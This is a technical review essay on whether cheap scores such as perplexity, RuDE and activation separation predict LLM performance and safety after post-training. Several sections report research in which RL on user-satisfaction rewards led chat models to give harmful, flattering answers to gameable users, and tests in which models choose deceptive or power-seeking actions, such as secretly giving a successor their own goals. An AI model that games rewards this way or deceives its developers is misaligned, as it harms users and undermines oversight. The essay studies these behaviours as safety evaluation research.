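Fine-tuning raised the average Kendall correlation between two benchmarks' model rankings from 0.52 to 0.76, and agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. On average, two benchmarks ranked 76% of model pairs in the same order before fine-tuning and 88% after. The change was largest for NQ-Open, a set of factual questions, whose average correlation with the other benchmarks rose from 0.23 to 0.74. Giving the models five worked examples in the prompt instead of fine-tuning them raised the overall average correlation only to 0.61.

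To measure perplexity, Guanhua Zhang and colleagues collected Wikipedia pages, StackExchange questions and abstracts of scientific papers, all from 2025, after the release of every model in the study. They left out the Gemma models because their software measured perplexity wrongly for that family. Among base models, perplexity before fine-tuning had an average Kendall correlation of 0.78 with benchmark results after fine-tuning, or about 89% pairwise accuracy. Among models that their developers had already post-trained, the correlation was only 0.51. Post-training tends to improve benchmark scores while making perplexity on ordinary text worse, which weakens the correlation. Perplexity is therefore more reliable for comparing candidates when it is measured on their base models.

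### What a narrow range does to a correlation

The two studies differ most visibly in how widely their candidates vary. In the study with 61 models, a single factor accounts for 86% of the variation in fine-tuned scores, and that factor rises with pretraining compute. This compute varies by a factor of more than 5,000 among the models with published training data sizes. A score can rank such models well by separating large models from small ones. Zeng and colleagues' variants, by contrast, were all the same size and had the same amount of extra training.

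Statisticians call this effect range restriction, and it has a simple formula. Suppose a score and an outcome have correlation r across a wide pool of models, and the outcome has unit variance. The straight line that best predicts the outcome from the score then explains a share r² of the variance, and the rest, 1 − r², is scatter around the line. Now keep only models with similar scores, so that the spread (standard deviation) of the score shrinks to a fraction u of what it was. If the line and the scatter stay the same, the explained part shrinks to r²u² while the scatter is still 1 − r². The new correlation is

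r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

With r = 0.9 and u = 0.3, the numerator is 0.27 and the denominator is √(0.19 + 0.073) = 0.513, so r′ is 0.53. By the conversion for normally distributed data, pairwise accuracy falls from 86% to 68%. The score's typical error is the same size as before, but the models are now closer together, so the same error more often puts them in the wrong order.

In the larger study, agreement between fine-tuned benchmarks fell below 0.76 in every size group when Guanhua Zhang and colleagues compared only models of similar size.

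| Parameters (billions) | Agreement before fine-tuning | Agreement after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| 1 to 2 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| 2 to 3 | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| 6 to 7 | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| 7 to 8 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| 9 to 10 | 0.15 | 0.43 |
| All models | 0.52 | 0.76 |

The groups are small, some with as few as five models, so the individual figures are rough. The formula gives a fall from 0.76 to 0.28 if the models with 7 to 8 billion parameters have about a fifth of the full spread. These figures compare benchmarks with each other, not with perplexity. But if even a model's fine-tuned result on one task is a poor predictor of its result on another within such a group, perplexity is unlikely to be much better. A developer choosing among free 7-billion-parameter models faces this problem, and the figure of 0.78 for base models of all sizes is far too high for that choice.

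### Why perplexity pointed the wrong way

Range restriction can't explain the result for the 50 variants. The fraction u is never negative, so r′ always has the same sign as r. Narrowing the range can therefore lower pairwise accuracy towards 50% but not below it, and perplexity's accuracy was 33 to 38%. Chance is also an unlikely explanation. Those accuracies correspond to Kendall correlations between −0.24 and −0.34. If perplexity were unrelated to the outcome, the correlation for 50 independent models would vary around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.10. The variants aren't fully independent, since many share an objective or a data mix, but the result is the same for all three groups of tasks.

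Another possible explanation is the difference in training objectives. Perplexity measures next-token prediction, so a variant trained for 100 billion tokens to fill in hidden stretches of text (span corruption) will do worse on it, though it may still have learned something useful for fine-tuning. The averages are consistent with this. The five variants trained only on span corruption had worse perplexity than the five trained only on next-token prediction with the same text and learning rates (about 2.9 against 2.6), but scored higher on commonsense after fine-tuning (73.8% against 70.6%).

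If differences in objective fully explained perplexity's failures, perplexity would predict well among variants with the same objective. Zeng and colleagues published the scores and settings of all 50 variants, so we can test this using only pairs that differ in one setting. The table gives the percentage of these pairs that perplexity orders correctly, excluding ties.

| What differs within the pair | Pairs | Commonsense | Document questions | Closed-book |
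|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 70 | 16 | 17 | 24 |
| Objective | 105 | 27 | 40 | 38 |
| Mix of text sources | 30 | 38 | 45 | 43 |

Perplexity predicts fine-tuned results worst when two variants differ only in learning rate. For all seven objectives, the highest learning rate, ten times the lowest, gave worse perplexity but better fine-tuned results on all three groups of tasks. Different objectives therefore contribute to the reversal, but the learning rate matters more. When the variants differ in their mix of text sources, perplexity does only slightly worse than chance, which could easily be noise with 30 pairs drawn from 12 variants.

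*Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found something similar in different models. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of pretraining, which improves the model's predictions of held-out text. Models whose learning rate stayed constant or fell only moderately had worse pretraining scores, yet often did as well or better after SFT. The reason is less clear. Lowering the rate may leave the weights in a state that suits the pretraining text but is harder to adapt.

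In other cases, fine-tuning removes the differences between models. *Evaluating Federated Pre-Training* (2026) compared models with very different perplexities after pretraining and found that the differences largely disappeared when every weight was fine-tuned on GLUE, a sentence classification benchmark. Perplexity would then predict which model is better after fine-tuning about as well as chance, but it wouldn't systematically favor the worse one.

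The two main studies are therefore compatible. Perplexity predicts fine-tuned performance when it differs between base models because one had more parameters or more training, since the extra compute improves both. When the difference comes from a setting such as the learning rate, the model with lower perplexity can perform worse after fine-tuning. A developer needs to know why the candidates' perplexities differ before using them to rank the models.

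The learning rate also explains some of the success of the best single score, the few-shot document score. All 12 variants that scored above 42% had one of the two highest learning rates, and the other 38 scored below 40%. Among pairs that differ only in learning rate, the score ordered fine-tuned commonsense results correctly 75% of the time. Among pairs that differ only in objective, its accuracy was 52% for commonsense, barely better than chance, but 71% for fine-tuned document questions, the task it resembles. For commonsense, the few-shot test was therefore mostly detecting a high learning rate, which the developer already knew. Preferring the higher learning rate correctly orders 90% of the pairs that differ only in learning rate, so a useful score would need to beat that baseline.

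### RuDE: judging replies instead of writing them

Perplexity treats all text alike, whereas post-training aims at good replies to requests. A base model can't easily be tested on such replies, because it has not learned to follow instructions. Li and colleagues, who use the term "post-training potential", get around this by asking whether the base model can recognize a good reply. Their method, RuDE (rubric-based discriminative evaluation), works as follows:

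1. Take a request that comes with a rubric, a list of things a good reply must do and mistakes it must avoid. For a doctor's question about cardiac arrest guidelines, one item requires the correct depth of chest compressions, and another penalizes recommending the wrong drug.
2. Have a strong model, Gemini 3 Pro, write a reply that meets the whole rubric. A second model, GPT-4.1, checks every item and sends the reply back for correction up to five times.
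3. Have Gemini write a worse reply of about the same length that breaks a chosen number of items, from one to five, and meets all the others. GPT-4.1 checks that it breaks exactly the intended ones.
4. Show the base model the request with both replies, labelled A and B in random order, after two worked examples, and see which one it prefers.

The discrimination score is the share of pairs in which the model prefers the better reply:

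S = average of 1[ log π(y⁺|x) > log π(y⁻|x) ]

Here y⁺ and y⁻ are the better and worse replies to request x, π is the base model, and 1[…] is one if the condition holds and zero otherwise. DPO trains on pairs of the same form. Li and colleagues argue that a base model that already favours the better replies needs to change less during DPO, and so should perform better afterwards.

Li and colleagues use controlled mistakes to set the difficulty. When they instead took the best and worst of 32 ordinary replies from a strong model, the differences were so subtle that GPT-5 picked the better of its own replies only 27% of the time. When they had a model rewrite one passage of a good reply to introduce a mistake, the edit was too obvious, with a 30-billion-parameter base model scoring 79% and a 235-billion-parameter one scoring 81%.

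The final set has 28,683 pairs from four areas: medicine, law and finance, complex instructions, and creative writing. Human checkers agreed with the labels on 92 of 100 randomly chosen pairs. Li and colleagues scored 16 base models, ranging from 4 billion to a trillion parameters, in about 100 GPU-hours total. They correlated the scores with how well each model's released instruction-tuned version did on the benchmark that the requests came from.

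| Area (benchmark) | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|
| Complex instructions (AdvancedIF) | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| Law and finance (PRBench) | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Medicine (HealthBench) | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Creative writing (WritingBench) | 0.62 | 0.63 |

The paper's summary reports a correlation above 90%, but the correlation is that high only for complex instructions. By the usual conversion, the four Pearson correlations correspond to pairwise accuracies of about 86, 80, 73 and 71%. The correlations are also imprecise because they are based on only 16 models. For creative writing, the 95% interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.85.

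A model that can't tell the replies apart should be right half the time, but Qwen2.5-7B scored between 39 and 44% in all four areas, even on the easiest pairs. Perhaps it sometimes failed to give a usable answer. If so, the score partly measures whether a base model can keep to a multiple-choice format, not just whether it can recognize quality.

### How much of RuDE is model size?

Ranking the 16 models by number of parameters gives almost the same order as ranking them by average RuDE score, with a Spearman correlation of 0.92. Larger models also tend to do better after post-training, so size alone could produce much of the correlation between RuDE scores and post-training outcomes. Li and colleagues compare RuDE with perplexity and with multiple-choice benchmarks such as MMLU, but parameter count is the most important comparison here.

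On complex instructions, where RuDE did best, perplexity predicted the outcome just as well, with a correlation of 0.93. RuDE's advantage is in medicine and law, where the correlations for perplexity were only 0.04 and 0.09. So RuDE probably picks up something that perplexity misses, at least in those two areas.

The outcomes also reflect differences in post-training, because each model's developer made the instruction-tuned version with its own data, methods and budget. In the notation A(M, R, T), the recipe R changes along with the base model M. A company that is good at pretraining is probably good at post-training too, which would raise the correlation even if the base models mattered less than they seem to. Differences in recipe could also add noise and lower it. Li and colleagues see the variety of recipes as a strength, because the score predicts results across many of them. Recipes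 vary even within the Qwen3 family, where the study uses a later instruction-tuned release of the 4-billion-parameter model than of the 8- and 14-billion-parameter ones.

Li and colleagues trained three base models on medical questions for 200 steps with the same reinforcement learning recipe, using rubric-based rewards.

| Base model | RuDE score in medicine (%) | Place after RL |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 63.6 | First |
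| Qwen3-4B | 53.9 | Second |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.7 | Third |

RuDE ranks the three models correctly, while parameter count gets one of the three pairs wrong because the 4-billion-parameter model beat the 7-billion-parameter one. This is the best evidence that RuDE measures more than size, but it is very limited. A random ordering of three models would be correct one time in six, and RuDE does better than parameter count on only one pair. Qwen3 is also a newer generation than Qwen2.5, so a developer might have expected its small model to do well for its size. The reward and the RuDE score are both based on rubrics, so the result may not carry over to a recipe with a different kind of reward.

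Li and colleagues acknowledge that a model could recognize good replies without being able to write them, and they describe a high score as necessary but not sufficient for a good result. The same applies to refusals.

### What the compliance score shows about safety

RuDE sorts the rubric items into four groups: competence, content, control and compliance. Compliance includes safety (refusing harmful requests, respecting ethical limits and adding disclaimers), keeping to a persona, and being useful to the person asking. On average, the 16 models chose the better reply in 52.0% of compliance pairs, compared with 49 to 50% for the other three groups. DeepSeek-V3.1 scored highest at 63.0%, and Qwen2.5-7B lowest at 39.6%.

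Compliance comes out as the strongest group, but it leads by about two points and its average is barely above chance. Even that lead is uncertain, because a second table in the paper gives the compliance average as 49.9%. The columns in that table appear to have shifted by one place, putting the compliance figures under the heading for the overall score.

The compliance score is also of little use for measuring safety in particular. It combines usefulness and refusal, which can conflict, into a single figure, so it can't show which one a model favours. The requests come from medicine, law, finance, instruction following and creative writing, so the safety items mostly concern careful advice, such as warning an elderly patient's pharmacist about a toxic drug, rather than jailbreaks. Compliance again correlates strongly with the number of parameters (Spearman correlation of 0.89). Li and colleagues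 relate RuDE to results on the four general benchmarks, not to refusal rates, so their data can't show whether a base model with high compliance becomes a safer assistant. Other researchers have directly tested scores that take little compute against safety outcomes.

An adapted version would be easy to build. It could pair a refusal with a compliant reply to each request, counting the refusal as better when the request is harmful and the compliant reply as better for a matching set of harmless requests. The two sets would need separate scores, because a base model that always ranks refusals higher would do well on the harmful set and badly on the harmless one.

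### Predicting what else fine-tuning will change

Qi Zhang and colleagues' sparse-autoencoder transferability score (STS) takes one model and one fine-tuning dataset and predicts which other subjects the fine-tuning will affect most, rather than ranking base models. For example, a developer who trains a model on mathematics may want to know whether its answers in law or biology will change too.

The score relies on a sparse autoencoder, which turns a model's activations at one layer into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many features correspond to a recognizable topic or concept. When Qi Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematics, the 100 features that changed most accounted for 25% of the total change. Setting the most-changed features to zero made the model much worse at mathematics, while removing random ones had little effect.

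The difficulty is to find these features before fine-tuning. Qi Zhang and colleagues use the fact that worked examples in a prompt affect a model somewhat as training on them would. The calculation has two steps:

1. Run the training questions through the model twice, once alone and once after two worked examples from the training data. For each feature j, average the squared difference between its two activations, and keep the set D of 100 features with the largest averages.
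2. Run questions from another subject through the model and add up the activations of the features in D. With h_j(x) for the activation of feature j on question x, the score is

STS = average over x of Σ_{j∈D} h_j(x)

A variant of the second step adds worked examples from the other subject and measures how much they change the features in D. In both versions, a high score means the subject uses the features that fine-tuning will alter.

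The first step works reasonably well. Of the 100 features it picked for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 57 were among the 100 that changed most in the actual fine-tuning. The same method found far fewer matches when applied to raw activations instead of autoencoder features, because fine-tuning spreads its changes more evenly across raw activations.

To test the whole score, Qi Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned three chat models, from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, on 817 mathematics problems. They measured the change in accuracy in each subject of MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. The Pearson correlation between the score and the change was above 0.7 for all three models. MMLU-Pro has only 14 subjects, so a correlation of 0.7 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.3 to 0.9. All three models were fine-tuned on the same mathematics problems, and some subjects, such as physics, are closer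 to mathematics than others, so a simple baseline might predict the changes nearly as well. One such baseline is how often each subject's questions involve calculation.

For alignability, STS is more relevant to whether safety survives later fine-tuning than to choosing a base model. A developer could use harmful requests as the "other subject" and check whether a customer's dataset is likely to alter the features those requests activate. A high score would be a reason to test the model's refusals again after fine-tuning. It would not show whether the model will refuse more or less, because the formula measures only how strongly a subject uses the altered features.

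Using STS to compare candidates would be harder. Each model needs its own sparse autoencoder, and separately trained autoencoders have different features on different scales, so a score of 5 for one model and 8 for another would not mean the second will change more. The developer would first have to fine-tune several models and learn how each one's scores relate to its results.

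## Have cheap scores predicted safety after training?

Hardly anyone has tested this directly, by scoring a set of base models, giving them all the same post-training and measuring how safe they became. In the RuDE paper, for example, the scores were compared only with general performance. The nearest evidence comes from four kinds of study, which differ in what researchers measured and when.

| What researchers measured | Models they measured | Outcome they compared it with |
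|---|---|---|
| Size, benchmark scores and behaviour | Chat models, before further RL | Harmful behaviour learned during that RL |
| Safety of a base model | Base models with deliberately altered pretraining data | Safety after post-training |
| Elasticity, the tendency to revert to pretraining behaviour | Base models after a little safety tuning | None |
| Separation of harmful and harmless prompts in the activations | Mostly finished models | Behaviour of the same models at that time |

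Only the experiments with altered pretraining data go from base models to safety after post-training, and they compare very few models.

### Eleven chat models in three environments

In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) started with 11 chat models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters that developers had already post-trained. They gave each model further RL that could reward harmful answers, and looked for measurements that would predict which models learned to give such answers.

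The RL took place in three simulated environments. In Therapy Talk, the model acts as a therapy chatbot for users with problems such as heavy drinking. In Action Advice, a general chatbot answers users who are thinking of doing something harmful for the first time, such as taking up smoking to stay thin. In Political QA, users ask for the model's opinion on political topics.

The reward was a second language model's estimate of how satisfied the user would be. Half the users were "gameable", meaning they wanted encouragement for a bad idea or agreement with their politics. The others preferred sound or balanced answers. The prompts contained clues to which kind of user was asking. The model wrote five answers to each prompt, and training made the answers with higher rewards more likely. The researchers ran the training with three seeds, using 600 prompts per run.

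A separate judge model rated the harmfulness of the answers from 1 to 10. The outcome measure was the largest gap during training between the ratings of answers to gameable users and of answers to other users. A large gap means the model had learned to give harmful answers to the users who would reward them. The table shows Spearman correlations between this gap and what was known about the models before training. Higher benchmark scores mean safer behaviour, so a benchmark that predicts safety after training should correlate negatively with the gap.

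| Known before the RL | Therapy Talk | Action Advice | Political QA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | −0.84 | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| General capability | −0.63 | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| Sycophancy | 0.31 | −0.87 | −0.57 |
| Discrimination (DiscrimEval) | −0.64 | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| Jailbreak resistance | −0.09 | 0.07 | 0.21 |
| Ethical choices in games (Machiavelli) | 0.13 | −0.05 | −0.28 |
| Social bias (BBQ) | 0.19 | −0.07 | −0.28 |
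| Social bias (CrowS-Pairs) | −0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 |
| Calibration of confidence | 0.44 | −0.11 | −0.15 |

Model size predicted the outcome well in all three environments, but larger models learned less harmful behaviour in Therapy Talk and more in Action Advice and Political QA. A developer who chose the largest model for Action Advice based only on the Therapy Talk results would probably have picked one of the worst. The Political QA figure is the least reliable, because leaving out a single model could lower it to 0.12.

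To find out why the direction changed, the researchers made Action Advice more like Therapy Talk in three steps. They first told the model it was a therapist, which alone removed the positive correlation with size. They then added notes describing the user as vulnerable, and finally made the two kinds of user write in the same style. After the last step, the correlations were close to those in Therapy Talk. These small changes to the training setup affected which models came out safer.

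Seven benchmarks in three environments make 21 tests. If none of the benchmarks had predictive value, about one test would be significant at the 5% level by chance, but three were. The sycophancy benchmark, which measures how readily a model adopts the user's stated opinion, had a p-value below 0.001 in Action Advice, so that result is unlikely to be due to chance. The two significant results for DiscrimEval have opposite signs and p-values of about 0.03, which is weak evidence after 21 tests. Jailbreak resistance, probably the closest of the seven to what developers usually mean by safety, had no significant result in any of the three environments.

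These results are weak evidence about base models, since all 11 models had already been through their makers' safety tuning. Eshuijs and colleagues also ran the Therapy Talk training on two base models with about 7 billion parameters. Both learned as much harmful behaviour as the smallest chat models, while chat models the size of the base models learned little or none. The apparent benefit of size in Therapy Talk therefore depended on earlier safety tuning, and size might not predict which base models learn less harmful behaviour.

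### Behaviour and surprise before training

The models' behaviour before RL was also a poor predictor of their safety afterwards. The Qwen chat models with 4, 7 and 14 billion parameters all started with a gap of zero in Therapy Talk. After RL, the 4-billion-parameter model had a larger gap than either of the two smallest Qwen models, while the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models stayed much safer.

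Before training, Eshuijs and colleagues also sampled 100 answers from each of the 11 models in each environment. Larger models tended to have smaller gaps in all three environments (correlations of −0.43 to −0.54, none of them significant), but after training they tended to have larger gaps in Action Advice and Political QA. This suggests that models with smaller starting gaps tended to end with larger ones in those two environments. The evidence is indirect because the researchers correlated the starting gap with model size, not with the final gap.

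Even if two models never give a harmful answer in a sample, one may be closer to giving it. The researchers therefore measured how surprising each starting model found harmful answers compared with safe ones:

relative surprise = log [ mean perplexity of harmful answers / mean perplexity of safe answers ]

A model with a perplexity of 12 on harmful answers and 6 on safe ones scores log 2, or 0.69. The correlation between this score and model size was between 0.00 and 0.13, so the score can't explain why larger models did better in one environment and worse in the others. A developer also couldn't have computed this version in advance, because the answers came from the training runs. Eshuijs and colleagues conclude that none of the measurements they tried can replace the training run.

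*From Data to Behavior* (2026) had partial success on a narrower problem, predicting how fine-tuning on a harmless dataset would change one model's rate of unsafe answers. Qwen3-14B's rate rose from 40.75% to 44.85% after fine-tuning on a dataset that never mentioned safety, and to 41.85% with one that discussed it. The forecasts of 52.10% and 47.25% ranked the two datasets correctly but were 7.3 and 5.4 points too high. A forecast of no change would have been off by only 4.1 and 1.1 points.

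### Safetywashing

A safety benchmark can also fail as a predictor because it mostly measures capability. Eshuijs and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Richard Ren and colleagues, who found that most safety benchmarks have this problem and called it "safetywashing". If scores on a benchmark rise with capability, a more capable model will appear safer even if its developer did no safety work. Such a benchmark also adds little to what a developer already knows from the model's size and general test results. Ren and colleagues did find a few safety benchmarks that were only weakly related to capability.

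Eshuijs and colleagues see their own results as extending this criticism to RL. However, most of their benchmarks must have failed for another reason. If two measures have correlations a and b with the same outcome, their correlation with each other has to lie between

ab − √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)) and ab + √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

In Action Advice, the outcome has a correlation of 0.90 with capability and 0.07 with jailbreak resistance, so the correlation between capability and jailbreak resistance is at most 0.50. The same calculation limits the correlation with capability to about 0.5 in either direction for both bias benchmarks, Machiavelli and calibration. These five can't have been close stand-ins for capability in this set of models, because they would then have predicted the outcome well.

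For sycophancy, the formula gives a correlation with capability of −0.57 or stronger. More capable models were more sycophantic, so the one benchmark that clearly worked was partly an inverse measure of capability. In Action Advice, that benchmark was also a slightly worse predictor than capability (0.87 against 0.90, ignoring the signs). The finding about safetywashing therefore still matters in 2026, but a benchmark that passes the safetywashing test may fail to predict safety after training.

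### Base models made safer on purpose

Experiments that change the pretraining data give better evidence that a base model's behaviour persists after post-training. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on either standard web text or a version designed to teach safety. For the safety version, they used another language model to rewrite harmful passages to explain the dangers. They also added conversations in which an assistant refuses harmful requests, added educational texts on why such requests are harmful, and flagged harmful text with a special marker.

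The researchers tested the base models by turning harmful requests into unfinished texts and checking how the models continued them. The attack success rate is the share of harmful prompts that produce a harmful result.

| Stage | Standard pretraining | Safety pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 44% | 11% |
| After safety tuning | Near zero | Near zero |
| After further training on maths problems | 38.8% | 8.4% |

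The models showed almost no difference in safety right after safety tuning, but the difference reappeared after harmless fine-tuning on school-level maths problems. In this experiment, the base-model score was therefore a better predictor of whether safety would survive further fine-tuning than of how safe a model was right after safety tuning.

The models may have differed in the middle row, though. Maini and colleagues describe the attack success rates after safety tuning as near zero, but they also write that the standard model's rate nearly quadrupled with the maths training. If it ended at 38.8%, it must have been about 10% before that training. The post-training also differed slightly, because the safety-pretrained model saw some examples with the harmfulness marker during tuning.

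Maini and colleagues also added their changes one at a time and measured attack success after the maths training.

| Pretraining data | Attack success |
|---|---|
| Standard web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest web text | 43.8% |
| Safest text plus rewritten harmful text | 33.6% |
| The same plus refusals | 25.1% |
| The same plus moral education | 20.0% |

The model originally trained on only the safest text ended up the least safe of the five. A developer who ranked the models from the lowest share of harmful text in their original data to the highest, which takes almost no compute to estimate, would have put it first. The researchers suggest that it had never learned to recognize harmful content and so couldn't respond to it properly.

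In October 2026, *Can Native Safety Travel?* reported giving some of the same protection to a standard base model, SmolLM2-1.7B, by using the safety-pretrained model of the same size as its teacher. The student kept its safety through maths fine-tuning better than a copy with only the usual safety tuning, and it was considerably more capable than its teacher. A low safety score for a base model therefore doesn't rule out robust safety later if the developer can change the training method.

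### Eleven variants before and after post-training

*Alignment Pretraining* comes closest to a direct test, because it reports the same kind of measurement before and after post-training. The researchers trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens, varying only the text about AI, and then gave each model the same SFT and DPO.

The test consists of 4,174 questions about situations an AI system might face, each with two possible actions. For example, a system designing its successor can make it follow the developers' goals or secretly make it follow the system's own goals. The misalignment rate is the percentage of questions on which the model picks the harmful action. The table gives rates for the 2,671 questions based on articles about AI safety. The rates after post-training come from tests that did not instruct the model to act as a helpful or harmless assistant.

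| Pretraining data | Base model | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 44.7% | 34.9% |
| Text about AI removed | 30.9% | 30.8% |
| Documents about misbehaving AI added | 50.8% | 26.9% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9.2% | 13.2% |

The model with the best base score was also the best after post-training, with less than half the rate of any other model. But the model with the worst base score came second. The paper suggests that a model that has seen a lot of bad behaviour represents it more clearly, which makes the behaviour easier to remove in post-training.

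The researchers had written the added documents to match these article questions, so the base score might have measured only how well the models remembered the documents. To check, they used 1,503 textbook-based questions for which they had written no documents. Adding documents about well-behaved AI lowered the base model's rate on these questions from 39.6% to 5.9%. After post-training, the rates were 29.2% without the added documents and 9.6% with them.

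Seven further variants combined these changes or added the documents only late in pretraining. Across all 11 variants, the Spearman correlation between the article-question rates before and after post-training is 0.82, and the base score puts 46 of the 55 pairs in the same order as the score after post-training. Six variants were trained on documents about well-behaved AI. The base score correctly orders all 30 pairs that match one of these six with one of the other five, but only eight of the 15 pairs within the six, where the correlation is 0.03.

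Post-training also made all six of those models worse. The best base model of all went from 0.9% to 15.2%. The researchers think this happened because the safety examples in post-training covered misuse and toxic content, while the test is about deception and power-seeking. Post-training aimed at the behaviour being tested might better preserve the base models' ranking, or it might bring all their scores so close to zero that the ranking no longer matters.

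Each variant had only one training run, which took about 20,000 GPU-hours, so some of the differences among the six may be due to chance.

### Would the same score rank ordinary models?

A developer usually has candidates that nobody has altered to make them especially safe or unsafe. Their scores are likely to be closer together, which makes them harder to rank. Across all 11 variants, the Pearson correlation is 0.92, but the six with documents about well-behaved AI have only about a tenth of the full spread in base scores. For these six, the range-restriction formula gives an expected correlation of about 0.25, which corresponds to 58% pairwise accuracy, close to the observed 53%.

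Ordinary models may not all be so similar. On the same questions, the finished version of Llama-2 7B picked the harmful action 44.1% of the time, while the finished version of OLMo-3 7B picked it 15.2% of the time. But their makers used different post-training, and the paper gives no scores for their base versions, so we can't tell from these results whether a base score would have predicted the gap.

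The reason scores differ also matters. In both pretraining projects, the researchers knew that the scores differed because they had changed the safety-related text. An ordinary model might score well because its training data happened to include many refusals, because it handles multiple-choice questions better, or because it tends to produce short, harmless continuations. Some of these advantages may survive post-training better than others. Two models that look alike at one stage can also diverge later, as Lu and colleagues found with copies that differed only after DPO.

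These experiments support using a base-model safety test to find large differences between models. If one candidate continues harmful texts 44% of the time and another 11%, the gap is a good reason to prefer the second, at least when later fine-tuning is likely. A gap of a few points is much less reliable.

### Elasticity as a score

The return of unsafe behaviour after maths training is an example of what Ji, Wang and colleagues call elasticity in *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024). They argue that a model tends to go back to its pretraining behaviour when it is trained further, because it learned that behaviour from far more data than it saw in alignment training.

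They compare the model to two springs joined end to end. The same force stretches the softer spring further. In the model, the amount of data in each stage plays the part of stiffness:

force ∝ (size of dataset) × (change in the model's fit to that dataset)

Suppose pretraining used 6 trillion tokens and safety tuning 24 billion, a ratio of 250. A small amount of new training should then worsen the model's fit to the safety data about 250 times as fast as its fit to the pretraining data. Ji and colleagues derive this relationship by treating training as data compression and assuming that the patterns in each dataset follow a particular heavy-tailed distribution. They call this assumption the theory's main weakness.

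They measured elasticity in two ways. To measure resistance, they fine-tuned a base model, saved three versions along the way, and then trained each version on answers from the others. Training a later version on an earlier version's answers produced a lower training loss than the reverse in all 27 comparisons, across three models and three datasets. Some gaps were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. The training answers also differed between the two directions, so the loss may be lower partly because the earlier versions' answers are easier to predict.

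Rebound is easier to interpret as a safety measure:

1. Fine-tune a base model on between 1,000 and 10,000 safe answers.
2. Fine-tune the result on between 100 and 2,000 unsafe answers.
3. Measure how quickly its safety falls.

Models that had seen more safe answers began safer, but their safety fell faster and ended lower. The fall slowed over time, which Ji and colleagues attribute to the models having almost returned to their pretraining behaviour. This rebound was stronger in larger Qwen models (0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters) and in versions of TinyLlama with more pretraining (2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens).

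Measuring rebound requires fine-tuning but takes little compute. If each answer has 200 tokens, 12,000 answers come to 2.4 million tokens, and training a model with 7 billion parameters on them takes about 10¹⁷ operations, roughly as many as the few-shot tests. But rebound may add little to what a developer already knows, because it rises with model size and the amount of pretraining data. Ji and colleagues compared three models for each factor and did not test whether rebound predicts later safety among models of the same size.

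Rebound measures how readily a model returns to its pretraining behaviour, so whether a high rebound is bad depends on what that behaviour was. In the *Safety Pretraining* experiment, the standard model's attack success rate started at 44% as a base model, fell to near zero, and then rose back to 38.8%. The safety-pretrained model had little unsafe behaviour to return to. A forecast of whether safety will survive might therefore need both the base model's safety and its rebound. Nobody has yet tested this combination on a set of ordinary models.

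### Measuring safety in the activations

Other scores measure how well a model's internal activations separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. They resemble the class-separation estimators from image classification. Borah, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Refusals*, propose the Alignment Quality Index (AQI), which combines two measures of how compact and how far apart the two groups are:

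AQI = λ/XBI + (1 − λ) CHI

XBI is the Xie–Beni index, CHI is the Calinski–Harabasz index, and λ is normally 0.5. Take n prompts, half of them safe and half unsafe. Let d be the distance between the centres of the two groups, and W the sum of the squared distances from each prompt to the centre of its own group. Then

1/XBI = nd²/W and CHI = (n − 2)nd²/(4W)

With equal groups, CHI is (n − 2)/4 times 1/XBI, so the two terms are the same measurement on different scales. With 1,000 prompts, CHI is about 250 times as large. Combining them adds no information, and the unscaled total depends heavily on how many prompts the developer uses.

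The main test used variants of one chat model, Llama-2-Chat 7B. The variant trained with DPO had an AQI of 0.85, the one trained with RL from human feedback 0.78, and the one with ordinary fine-tuning and no safety data 0.65. Ratings by other language models gave the same order. The fourth case, with an AQI of 0.40, was the DPO variant given hostile prompts, so the test ranks only three models.

A model could also separate AQI's safe and unsafe prompts by topic or style, without representing harmfulness. The safe prompts come from MMLU, a set of exam questions, and the unsafe ones come from collections of harmful requests and hate speech. Borah and colleagues warn that an AQI of 0.70 in one model may not mean the same as 0.70 in another, because architectures differ. A developer therefore can't use raw AQI values to choose among unrelated base models.

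The paper comes closest to a forecast with one model, whose AQI fell from 0.85 to 0.68 after harmless fine-tuning while the ratings of its answers hardly changed. Borah and colleagues present the drop as an early warning, but they did not show that the model's answers later became less safe, which would be needed to confirm it.

Messenger (2026), in *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis*, used better-matched prompts and more models. Each of the 16 pairs for harmful content contains a harmful request and a similar harmless one. The score takes the direction in activation space from the average harmless prompt to the average harmful one, and measures the separation along it:

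separation = (mean for harmful − mean for harmless) / pooled standard deviation

The 14 models included ordinary chat models, base models, and chat models that others had modified to comply with harmful requests. Messenger compared their separation with how often they complied with 20 harmful requests. The Pearson correlation was −0.546 (p = 0.043), so models with greater separation tended to comply less. The Spearman correlation was −0.423 and not statistically significant.

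Much of this relationship comes from the contrast between models with working safety tuning and models without it. Seven of the 14 were ordinary chat models. One of them, from Mistral, had a separation of only 1.39 and complied 95% of the time. Among the other six, separation ranged from 4.55 to 8.37 and compliance from 5% to 57%, but the two measures had a correlation of only 0.04. The score distinguished the Mistral model, which had little working safety tuning, but couldn't rank the other six by compliance. One possible reason is that harmfulness can remain decodable while refusal weakens, as Cao and colleagues found.

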